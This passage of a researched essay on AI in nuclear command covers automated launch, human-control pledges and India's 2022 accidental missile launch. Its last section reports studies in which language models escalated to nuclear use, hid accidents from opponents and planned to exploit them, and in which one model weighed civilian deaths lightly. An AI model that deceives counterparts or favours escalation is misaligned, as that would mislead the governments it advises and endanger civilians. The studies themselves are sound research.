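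Hackers might also trigger a launch or prevent one. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An enemy may not need to break in, because it could manipulate the data an AI system receives, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

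There are safer ways than automation to keep an attacker from profiting by killing the president. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave officers authority to launch in some circumstances. An officer might launch without good reason, but can at least doubt a warning. The United States also has missile submarines at sea, which don't have to fire within minutes. More durable communications would help a human order reach them, so a computer wouldn't have to give it. Lowther and McGiffin's argument about time therefore supports strengthening the command system more than it supports automating the decision.

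### Fewer attacks, more nuclear launches

Automating nuclear retaliation may make nuclear use more likely even if it prevents attacks. Suppose a state threatens to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, so that nuclear use begins only if that state launches them.

| | Human decision | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an invasion in a year | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of nuclear retaliation after an invasion | 50% | 95% |
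| Chance of an accidental launch in a year without an invasion | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total chance of nuclear use in a year | 1.0% | 1.9% |

With a human decision, the total is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

With automated launch, it is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0194

Automation halves the chance of an invasion but nearly doubles the chance of retaliation after one. The yearly chance of a retaliatory launch therefore falls only from 1% to 0.95%, while accidental launches add almost one percentage point. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one nuclear launch rises from 26% to 44%.

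The state might still think automation worthwhile if it feared invasion enough. With these numbers, automation lowers the total expected loss only if an invasion would do more than about 93% as much harm as nuclear use. If the original attack were itself nuclear, however, the chance of nuclear use by either side would stay at about 2%, because the attacks that automation prevented would offset the accidents it caused.

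The result also depends on the accident rate. If the yearly chance of an accidental launch were below about 0.06%, automation would reduce nuclear use even in the case of a conventional invasion. But a state could not easily confirm that its system was that safe. A system with a 1% yearly chance of an accident would have a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one, so such a record would be weak evidence of safety.

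### The Estonia experiments

Perimeter was for defence, but a state could also automate a nuclear threat to protect territory it has seized. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail doubt that such threats work, citing the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and failed to make India accept the result. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make such threats more effective.

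They surveyed 800 British people in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

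In the first survey's non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, AI would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a "computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. The second survey dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because an automated system might have an override. The MPs also read this milder wording. Each MP saw both versions, in random order, while each member of the public saw only one.

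The table shows how automating the threat changed the answers.

| | Public, first survey | Public, second survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

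These results are from the version in the journal International Organization. The War on the Rocks article says automation made the public "over 13 percentage points" more likely to expect a launch, a figure that probably comes from the second survey.

In the first survey, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% supported crossing it in each version. Automation did not significantly increase people's sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes some of these answers close to their limits.

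The results fit Schelling's theory less well than they first appear to. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and that of an accident without crossing it by about 13. Taken literally, these answers mean that automation gave people no extra reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down, but this makes sense only if backing down reduces the danger. People may have assumed that Russia would then switch the system off, or they may never have compared the two risks.

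The MPs' answers raise the same difficulty. In the 2025 version of the paper, they put the chance of nuclear use after crossing the line at 38.5% for the ordinary threat and 39.1% for the automated one, and the chance of accidental use at 26.3% and 28.2%. By their estimates, obeying Putin would remove only about 30% of the danger.

Automation made MPs more willing to back down even though they found the threat no more credible, and the reason is unclear. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology that nobody can bargain with, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters because the threat was unprecedented.

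The difference may also have been due to chance. It was nine points, which amounts to ten or eleven MPs, with a p-value of about 0.02. Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two versions on three outcomes. If automation had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong. The much larger second survey of the public found no significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

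Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. After reading a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, MPs put the chance at 34.3%. The explicit threat without automation raised their estimate by about four percentage points, and automation added less than one.

### Would the target believe it?

Participants in the experiments were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, the target would have to judge whether the threatening leader had given up control or was bluffing. If automation makes threats more effective, states have a reason to claim they use it without taking the risk of doing so. They are also unlikely to prove the claim by sharing the source code, because it might show an enemy how to defeat the system.

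Doubt about whether the system was on would weaken the effect. If people thought the chance was one in four, and their estimates changed in proportion, the 12-point increase in the first survey would shrink to about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a country that is losing a war or an autocrat who distrusts the army. Intercepted messages or spies might also support it.

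They describe the 9-to-13-point effects as "meaningful but modest", which seems fair for the 13 points among the public but generous for the 9 among MPs. The experiments are better evidence that automation increases public fear than that it would win a confrontation, but they show that a leader could have a reason to automate a nuclear threat even knowing the system is dangerous.

### Which states are most likely to automate?

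Horowitz expects states with a less secure second strike to take more risks with AI. If so, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted by automation, because they may see themselves as highly vulnerable. Russia may also be tempted, because its weaker conventional forces could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war with the United States. Horowitz connects this to Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. The United States, by contrast, decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber.

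In the worked example, automating retaliation might halve an insecure state's chance of being attacked, from 2% to 1%. For a state whose enemies already expect certain retaliation, it might cut the chance only from 0.1% to 0.09%. Both would accept the same risk of an accidental launch, so the second, more confident state would have little reason to automate.

The type of government may also matter. Delegating authority to officers protects against an attack that kills the leader, but an autocrat may fear that the officers will disobey or stage a coup. An algorithm would leave fewer people between the leader and a launch. But leaders of all kinds dislike losing control over nuclear weapons, and militaries want systems that work. Horowitz calls it an empirical question which states will automate. Perimeter is the only close precedent, so the argument about second-strike confidence remains a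 plausible prediction.

If it is right, the states that most need agreements against automated launch will be reluctant to join them. Horowitz expects countries with less secure forces to be less willing to negotiate or sign. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike capabilities to reduce the temptation to automate. The United States can easily follow that advice at home, but applying it to North Korea would mean accepting a more secure North Korean arsenal.

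### Promises of human control

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July, lists their statements but has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use |
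| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| China | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, affirmed jointly with the United States |
| Britain, France and Pakistan | 2024 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control |

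Russia's statement is the most significant recent change, because Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from the agreement President Biden made with China's Xi Jinping.

Promises to keep nuclear decisions under human control are vaguer than they look. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about what "human control" and "human in the loop" mean. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. Section 1638 of a recent US defence act says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This is weaker than a prohibition on fully autonomous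 nuclear decisions, which is how AI Frontiers describes the section.

Perimeter is a useful test of these promises. If an official in the bunker made the final decision, Russia could say that human judgment played a decisive role, even though a machine had given that official the authority to launch and supplied most of the evidence. A stricter promise would specify who must decide, what independent information that person needs, and whether a computer may transfer the authority to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

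Governments are not close to such an agreement. According to the July fact sheet, the major nuclear powers were not holding active talks on putting the principle into practice or enforcing it. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball called for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and for technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

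Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated launch but admit that verifying compliance might be impossible. This is a serious weakness in a ban on defensive systems like Perimeter, which a state could build and keep secret. Verification matters less for threats like the one in the Estonia scenario, because a state that wants to frighten others with an automated system has to tell them about it. A ban could give other governments an agreed reason to impose sanctions as soon as a leader made such a threat, whether or not the system existed.

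## The missile India fired into Pakistan by accident in 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during an inspection, although nobody in authority had decided to attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and for two days Pakistan had to interpret this execution error without an explanation from India. An accidental launch like this can happen without an automated launch system.

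*Flying Under The Radar*, the Federation of American Scientists' reconstruction of the accident and the fullest one public, calls it "almost certainly a historical first" between nuclear-armed states. But a footnote mentions a possible precedent from 1986, when a Soviet missile went off course and landed in China.

### Seven minutes of flight

At 18:43 Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object near the Indian city of Sirsa, 104 km inside India. The object flew southwest, turned northwest and crossed the border three minutes later. It crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu at 18:50, after flying 124 km inside the country. It carried no warhead and damaged civilian property but hurt nobody. The debris and flight data suggested that it was a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia, and the Indian Air Force later confirmed this in court.

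Pakistani officials called their tracking "perfect". Indian officials replied that the missile had taken off near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists thinks India is probably right, because a BrahMos base is known near Ambala but not near Sirsa. Pakistan's figures also imply that the missile averaged less than twice the speed of sound inside Pakistan, but its air force reported a speed of two and a half to three times. The missile may have slowed down. Tracking errors could matter a great deal in a crisis, because the launch site and the apparent target are among the few early clues to what an attacker intends.

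Pakistan did not fire back or try to shoot the missile down. Its officials explained that their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones. But the air force stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours, and it reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

The two militaries have hotlines for such emergencies, but Pakistani officials said India did not use them. Pakistan described the incident to the press on 10 March. India admitted the launch only on 11 March, when it expressed regret and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Kimball (2022) contrasted the delay with a 2005 agreement that requires each country to give the other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. That agreement did not strictly apply, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile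 and the launch was not a test.

### A human error

India's explanation soon changed. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that the missile had gone off during maintenance and inspection, according to Rediff (2022). He did not mention the technical malfunction that India had first blamed, and serving officers pointed out the omission to The Wire. In August the air force dismissed three officers after an official inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures, as Kadidal (2022) reported in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*.

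More details emerged because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. According to The Economic Times, the air force replied that the crew had failed to disconnect the "combat connectors", which join the missiles to the launcher's junction box, before the launcher set off in a road convoy. It also said that the crew knew the missiles were still connected and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act".

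Sharma answered that the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). He also said that the commanding officer had changed the planned demonstration from one missile to three without telling him. In the original petition, he accused two other officers of overriding safety pop-ups and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force called the allegations against the more senior of the two baseless.

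Together, these accounts suggest that the crew was going through a launch sequence for a visiting officer while live missiles were still connected. If so, the accident resembles NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, in which a simulated attack reached the live warning display.

The error was human and procedural. The Federation of American Scientists noted that India had a financial reason to prefer this explanation, because it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million and a technical fault might have put off other buyers. But Sharma, who had strong reason to blame the missile, also blamed people and procedures. If his account of the warnings is right, the launcher's software worked properly and people ignored the warnings it gave.

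### Accident or attack?

Pakistan's problem can be expressed in odds, using invented numbers. Suppose that before considering any details, Pakistan thinks a missile from India is equally likely to be an attack or an accident, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 1. A single unarmed missile with nothing following it would be a very strange attack but a fairly typical accident. If this evidence is 50 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, then

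odds of an attack = 1/1 × 1/50 = 1/50

The probability of an attack is therefore 1/51, or about 2%.

Pakistan did not have all this evidence while the missile was in the air. Its radar operators could see that there was only one missile, but not whether it was armed or whether more would follow. Suppose a lone missile is only five times as likely in an accident as in an attack. The next table shows how the probability of an attack changes as the evidence comes in, and how it would differ in a crisis where Pakistan already thought an attack ten times as likely as an accident.

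| Evidence | Attack and accident equally likely beforehand | Attack ten times as likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One missile is in the air | 17% | 67% |
| It has landed unarmed and nothing has followed | 2% | 17% |

Waiting a few minutes does more to prevent a mistake in the crisis, where it lowers the probability of an attack by 50 percentage points, compared with 15 outside it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the same accident could have been very dangerous during the 2019 fighting. Pakistan pointedly activated the authority that controls its nuclear weapons during that crisis.

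In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan. An aide to Pakistan's prime minister said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the one heading for Nur Khan airbase was nuclear, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls that figure unverified. No public evidence shows that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, though a Pakistani official has called it nuclear-capable. If the aide's figure is even roughly right, Pakistan had to judge whether the missile was nuclear before it could see its effects.

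A lone unarmed missile is also weak evidence against a milder hostile act, such as a test of Pakistan's air defences, because a government running such a test might fire exactly one unarmed missile and then call it an accident. Kazmi, writing for the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that the launch was most likely deliberate. If a test and an accident would look the same on radar, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the radar evidence should not change how strongly Pakistan already suspected a test.

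Other evidence makes a deliberate test unlikely. India dismissed three officers and then defended the dismissals in open court, which was probably more than a cover story would have required. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the judges that India "stood embarrassed" and that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", as quoted in The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The lawyer had a reason to stress how serious the error was, but a government hiding a deliberate test would have had little reason to draw attention to the launch. Pakistan, however, had rejected India's internal inquiry in August 2022 and demanded a joint one.

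### When many systems fail together

An accident looks more like an attack when many weapons go wrong at once. Suppose several launchers fire together, or a swarm of drones crosses a border, in a way that is five times as likely in an attack as in an accident. In a calm period, when the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of an attack rises to 83%. In a crisis, when an attack already seemed ten times as likely as an accident, it rises to 98%. The leader with a 90% threshold in the earlier examples would wait in the calm period and strike in the crisis.

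A government that assumes accidents are independent will be even more suspicious. Suppose a country has 20 launchers, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of firing by accident each day (invented figures again). If the accidents are independent, the chance of five or more launchers firing on the same day is about 1 in 6 quadrillion, so anyone who sees five missiles will rule out an accident. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each day that a faulty software update sets off the whole fleet. An accident involving five or more launchers is then billions of times as likely as in the first calculation. Leaders can make a fatal mistake by ignoring correlated errors in the other side's weapons, as well as in their own sensors.

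India may have come close to firing several missiles by accident. The inquiry faulted the convoy commander for not making sure that all the loaded missiles were disconnected, and Sharma said the demonstration involved three. If all three had crossed the border together, Pakistan would have had far less reason to suspect an accident.

A shared software fault is also difficult to prove. The Indian inquiry could question 16 witnesses about who left a connector attached. After a software failure, the main evidence might be computer logs, which the state that owned the system could have altered, and secret code, which that state would be unwilling to share. Horowitz sees this as a particular problem with software, because a state may be unable to show that an accident really was an accident.

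A state that believes the explanation may still feel it has to act. A disconnected missile is no longer a danger, but a faulty update may remain in every launcher that has not yet fired. If the victim expects more accidental launches, it could see destroying the other launchers as self-defence. The owner would need to shut down the whole fleet in a way the victim could see, which would be very hard during a crisis.

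### Reactions at machine speed

Pakistan could wait because it did not have to respond within seven minutes. Automated forces might respond before anyone learned that a missile was unarmed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, explored this problem with a wargame in which people commanded imaginary autonomous forces. Researchers have since put simulated accidents into crises played out between language models.

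The game was set in a future where China was the dominant regional power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. They had also speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much.

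The players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. The speed of those systems then led to inadvertent escalation that the players did not expect and could not manage. The fighting eventually killed people, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". This fits another of the game's findings, that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a stronger response to human deaths.

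Using autonomy as a signal resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. If both sides do it, neither can easily back down.

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Burgess Laird, a contributor to the report, gave an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side reduces its operations to leave room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. After the missile landed in 2022, the lull that followed was Pakistan's best evidence that it was not under attack.

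The wargame is weak evidence about how often such escalation would happen. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks found that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds. The autonomous forces were imaginary, so their behavior depended on the game's assumptions. The game shows that experienced people can lose control of fast systems in a plausible scenario, but a different group might have kept control.

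### The flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated systems reacted to one another faster than people could follow. It began with a large sale of futures contracts linked to the US stock market. High-speed trading programs then amplified the fall in prices by rapidly trading back and forth. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* says that people made it worse by selling some of their own shares. This could happen without any program malfunctioning badly, because selling into a falling market can be rational for each trader even when the combined result is disastrous for all of them.

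The analogy fails on the most important point, which is how to stop. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and American markets introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks after 2010, but no authority can halt both sides of a war. Share prices also recovered most of their losses within the day, while a missile strike can't be reversed.

*Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty requiring a similar circuit breaker in every military AI system. It would pause offensive operations, but not surveillance, if a conflict spread too quickly, as measured by factors such as the number of combatants and fronts. The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might keep its actions just below the limit. States would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because a state whose weapons kept operating could attack an enemy whose weapons had paused, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that secret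 software worked as promised.

### Making an accident believable

A prompt phone call is a more modest remedy. To see how much it could help, suppose that a government reports an accident within an hour after 90% of real accidents and falsely makes the same report after 30% of attacks. These figures are invented, and the starting points in the table come from the earlier example of a lone unarmed missile.

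| | Equally likely beforehand | Attack ten times as likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack before any call | 2% | 17% |
| After a prompt call | 0.7% | 6% |
| After an hour of silence | 12% | 58% |

A call reporting an accident helps even though the caller might be lying, because a government is more likely to call after an accident than after an attack. Silence is much more damaging in a crisis, where it makes an attack the more likely explanation. In practice, silence may be weaker evidence of an attack, because officials often hide embarrassing mistakes. If governments stayed silent for the first hour after 60% of real accidents, an hour of silence would barely change the probability of an attack. An agreement to report accidents quickly would therefore make a call more reassuring but silence more alarming.

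A call is more convincing if it contains details the other side can check. India could have told Pakistan within minutes that one unarmed missile was in the air and roughly where it would land. It could also have offered to keep its other launchers switched off while Pakistan watched. But an honest account could have revealed secrets. Indian defence sources said the missile followed the route it would have taken in a war, which may help explain why India was slow to discuss the accident.

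Hotlines can work between India and Pakistan when both want to use them. *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) reports that the fighting of May 2025 ended with a ceasefire reached through contact between their chiefs of military operations, with the United States doing most of the mediation. That conflict included another apparent execution error. India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, said in August 2026 that an Indian drone hunting for radars had run low on fuel and hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described the site as nuclear. Chauhan's admission came 15 months after the fighting, too late to influence Pakistan's decisions during it. Even an immediate admission might not have convinced Pakistan, which was already under deliberate attack.

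Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to prepare for such failures. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent misunderstandings between their navies. That agreement set up notification procedures and information sharing, and Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would give states a forum to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and an incentive to tell each other when one goes wrong. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

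Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Naval officers can see another ship's course but not how much autonomy a drone has, so they would still be unsure whether a person had ordered what it did. Governments may also refuse to share information that could expose a weakness or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. They would accept a shared reporting procedure more easily than shared code, and such a procedure would have addressed India's most obvious failure in 2022.

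States can also reduce accidents without an agreement. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to join or broke its promises. One small drawback of such rules is that as accidents become rarer, any that still happen look more like attacks. In the first example, halving the number of accidents but not attacks would raise the probability that a lone unarmed missile was an attack from about 2% to 4%. That increase seems well worth accepting for half as many accidents.

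## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An accidental launch is an error that happens after the decisions have been made. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also cause errors in the decisions themselves, because governments can ask them what to do. Since 2024, researchers have put these models in charge of invented countries, or asked them to advise real ones, and recorded what they chose.

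Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play rival nations in an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training step in which people's ratings steer a model's answers.

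*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more studies from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

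### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes the most detailed simulation so far. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The game gave each option a value of up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side won the game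 if its lead in territory was large enough.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Chose full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 0% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the first row, which begins with a nuclear strike on a military target. Threats against cities rank above tactical strikes on the ladder, so a model that made such a threat without using any weapon would also count. Payne reports three threats of this kind before any nuclear use. A game also counts if a side reached this level only once, and games lasted 16 turns on average. According to the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model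 took actions at this level in at most 11% of its turns.

The models sometimes de-escalated by using less violence, but they never made a concession. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action that any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices.

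Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without one, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games compared with all six without one.

Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, which is a serious problem. In one deadline scenario, each player was told that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, a mention of the nuclear taboo was followed by the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. The open-ended scenarios dealt with alliances and shifts in power, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to higher stakes, or to a strong hint,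 as well as to the deadlines.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not foresee the change in its behavior. In one game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. Claude's forecast was reasonable given its opponent's record, but that record came from turns in which GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

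### Execution errors near the top of the ladder

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the game would replace the action with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

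Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, one step below full war. In the other it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, three steps below, so only the largest possible accident could have led to full war. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war, on turn 4 of a game in which, according to the scenario, the enemy was about to strike first.

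The paper's main text explains this, but four footnotes still say that GPT-5.2 "chose" full nuclear war. One adds that the model described the choice as "controlled" and "limited", words it had used for the smaller campaign. A reader who relied on that footnote would think GPT-5.2 had called the destruction of cities a limited measure.

A fair criticism in the LessWrong post is that accidents in the simulation could only make actions more escalatory, and that the paper includes them in each model's totals. An accident could also turn a nuclear test into a nuclear strike, so some of the tactical use in the table may not have been deliberate either. Real execution errors can also make an action less escalatory, as when a missile fails to launch.

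Even so, the game illustrates why the same error does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose the chance of an accident is 15%, and accidents of one, two and three steps are equally likely (the paper does not give the split).

| Chosen action | Steps below full nuclear war | Chance that an accident causes full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland | 4 | 0% |
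| Several tactical strikes | 3 | 5% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 2 | 10% |
| Final nuclear warning | 1 | 15% |

A leader who issues the final warning in four successive turns has a 48% chance of starting a full nuclear war without choosing to. If war would cause a loss of 1,000 and a successful warning a gain of 50 (invented values), a single warning has an expected loss from war of 150, three times the gain. A leader who assumes that orders always produce the intended action would still issue the warning.

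The safest rule in this game would be to stay enough steps away from full war that even the largest possible accident couldn't reach it. Real leaders have no such steps to measure their distance from war. They also can't use the risk of an accident to bargain, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", unless the opponent knows about the risk.

### How opponents read the accidents

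Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did. Some planned to benefit from accidents instead. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this "madman" image to secure its gains.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had an "escalation bias" and that its signals were unreliable. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character rather than their circumstances.

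The opponents had some reason to assume that Claude had escalated deliberately, because Claude often did go further than it had announced. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the three models' actions went well beyond their announcements about 105 times. At most 46 of those cases were accidents, so deliberate escalation was the better guess. But accidents could still explain up to 44% of the cases, so the possibility deserved serious attention, especially from a model that had already had an accident of its own.

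The game's design also encouraged the models to mistake accidents for deception. Under the heading "significant past deceptions", it listed an opponent's largest nuclear escalations beyond what the opponent had said it intended. A large accidental escalation would have gone on the same list. An intelligence service that records every unexpected missile launch as enemy deception would have the same trouble recognising an accident.

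No model sent a message admitting an accident, so an opponent couldn't tell from silence whether one had happened. An honest message might have helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

### Values that the state did not choose

A model can get every fact and probability right and still give a government bad advice if it weighs the possible outcomes differently from that government. *The Prompt War*, the 2025 experiment on military intervention, measured how one model weighs them. Its author, Maxim Chupilkin, gave all 640 scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, which scored each from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade), with an average of 35.

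| Change in the scenario | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation goes from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
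| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |

The scenarios raised military deaths at least tenfold but could raise civilian deaths by as little as a factor of two. The two effects are therefore not directly comparable, and the results do not prove that the model gives civilian deaths the least weight. In the table, however, a popular war got a much higher score even when it killed thousands more civilians.

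A government could change the values of its AI adviser just by changing supplier. Four other models answered one of the five types of scenario, a war over spheres of influence. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave 39. A likely victory even lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by almost 8 points. *The Prompt War* calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models, which is hard to reconcile with these differences.

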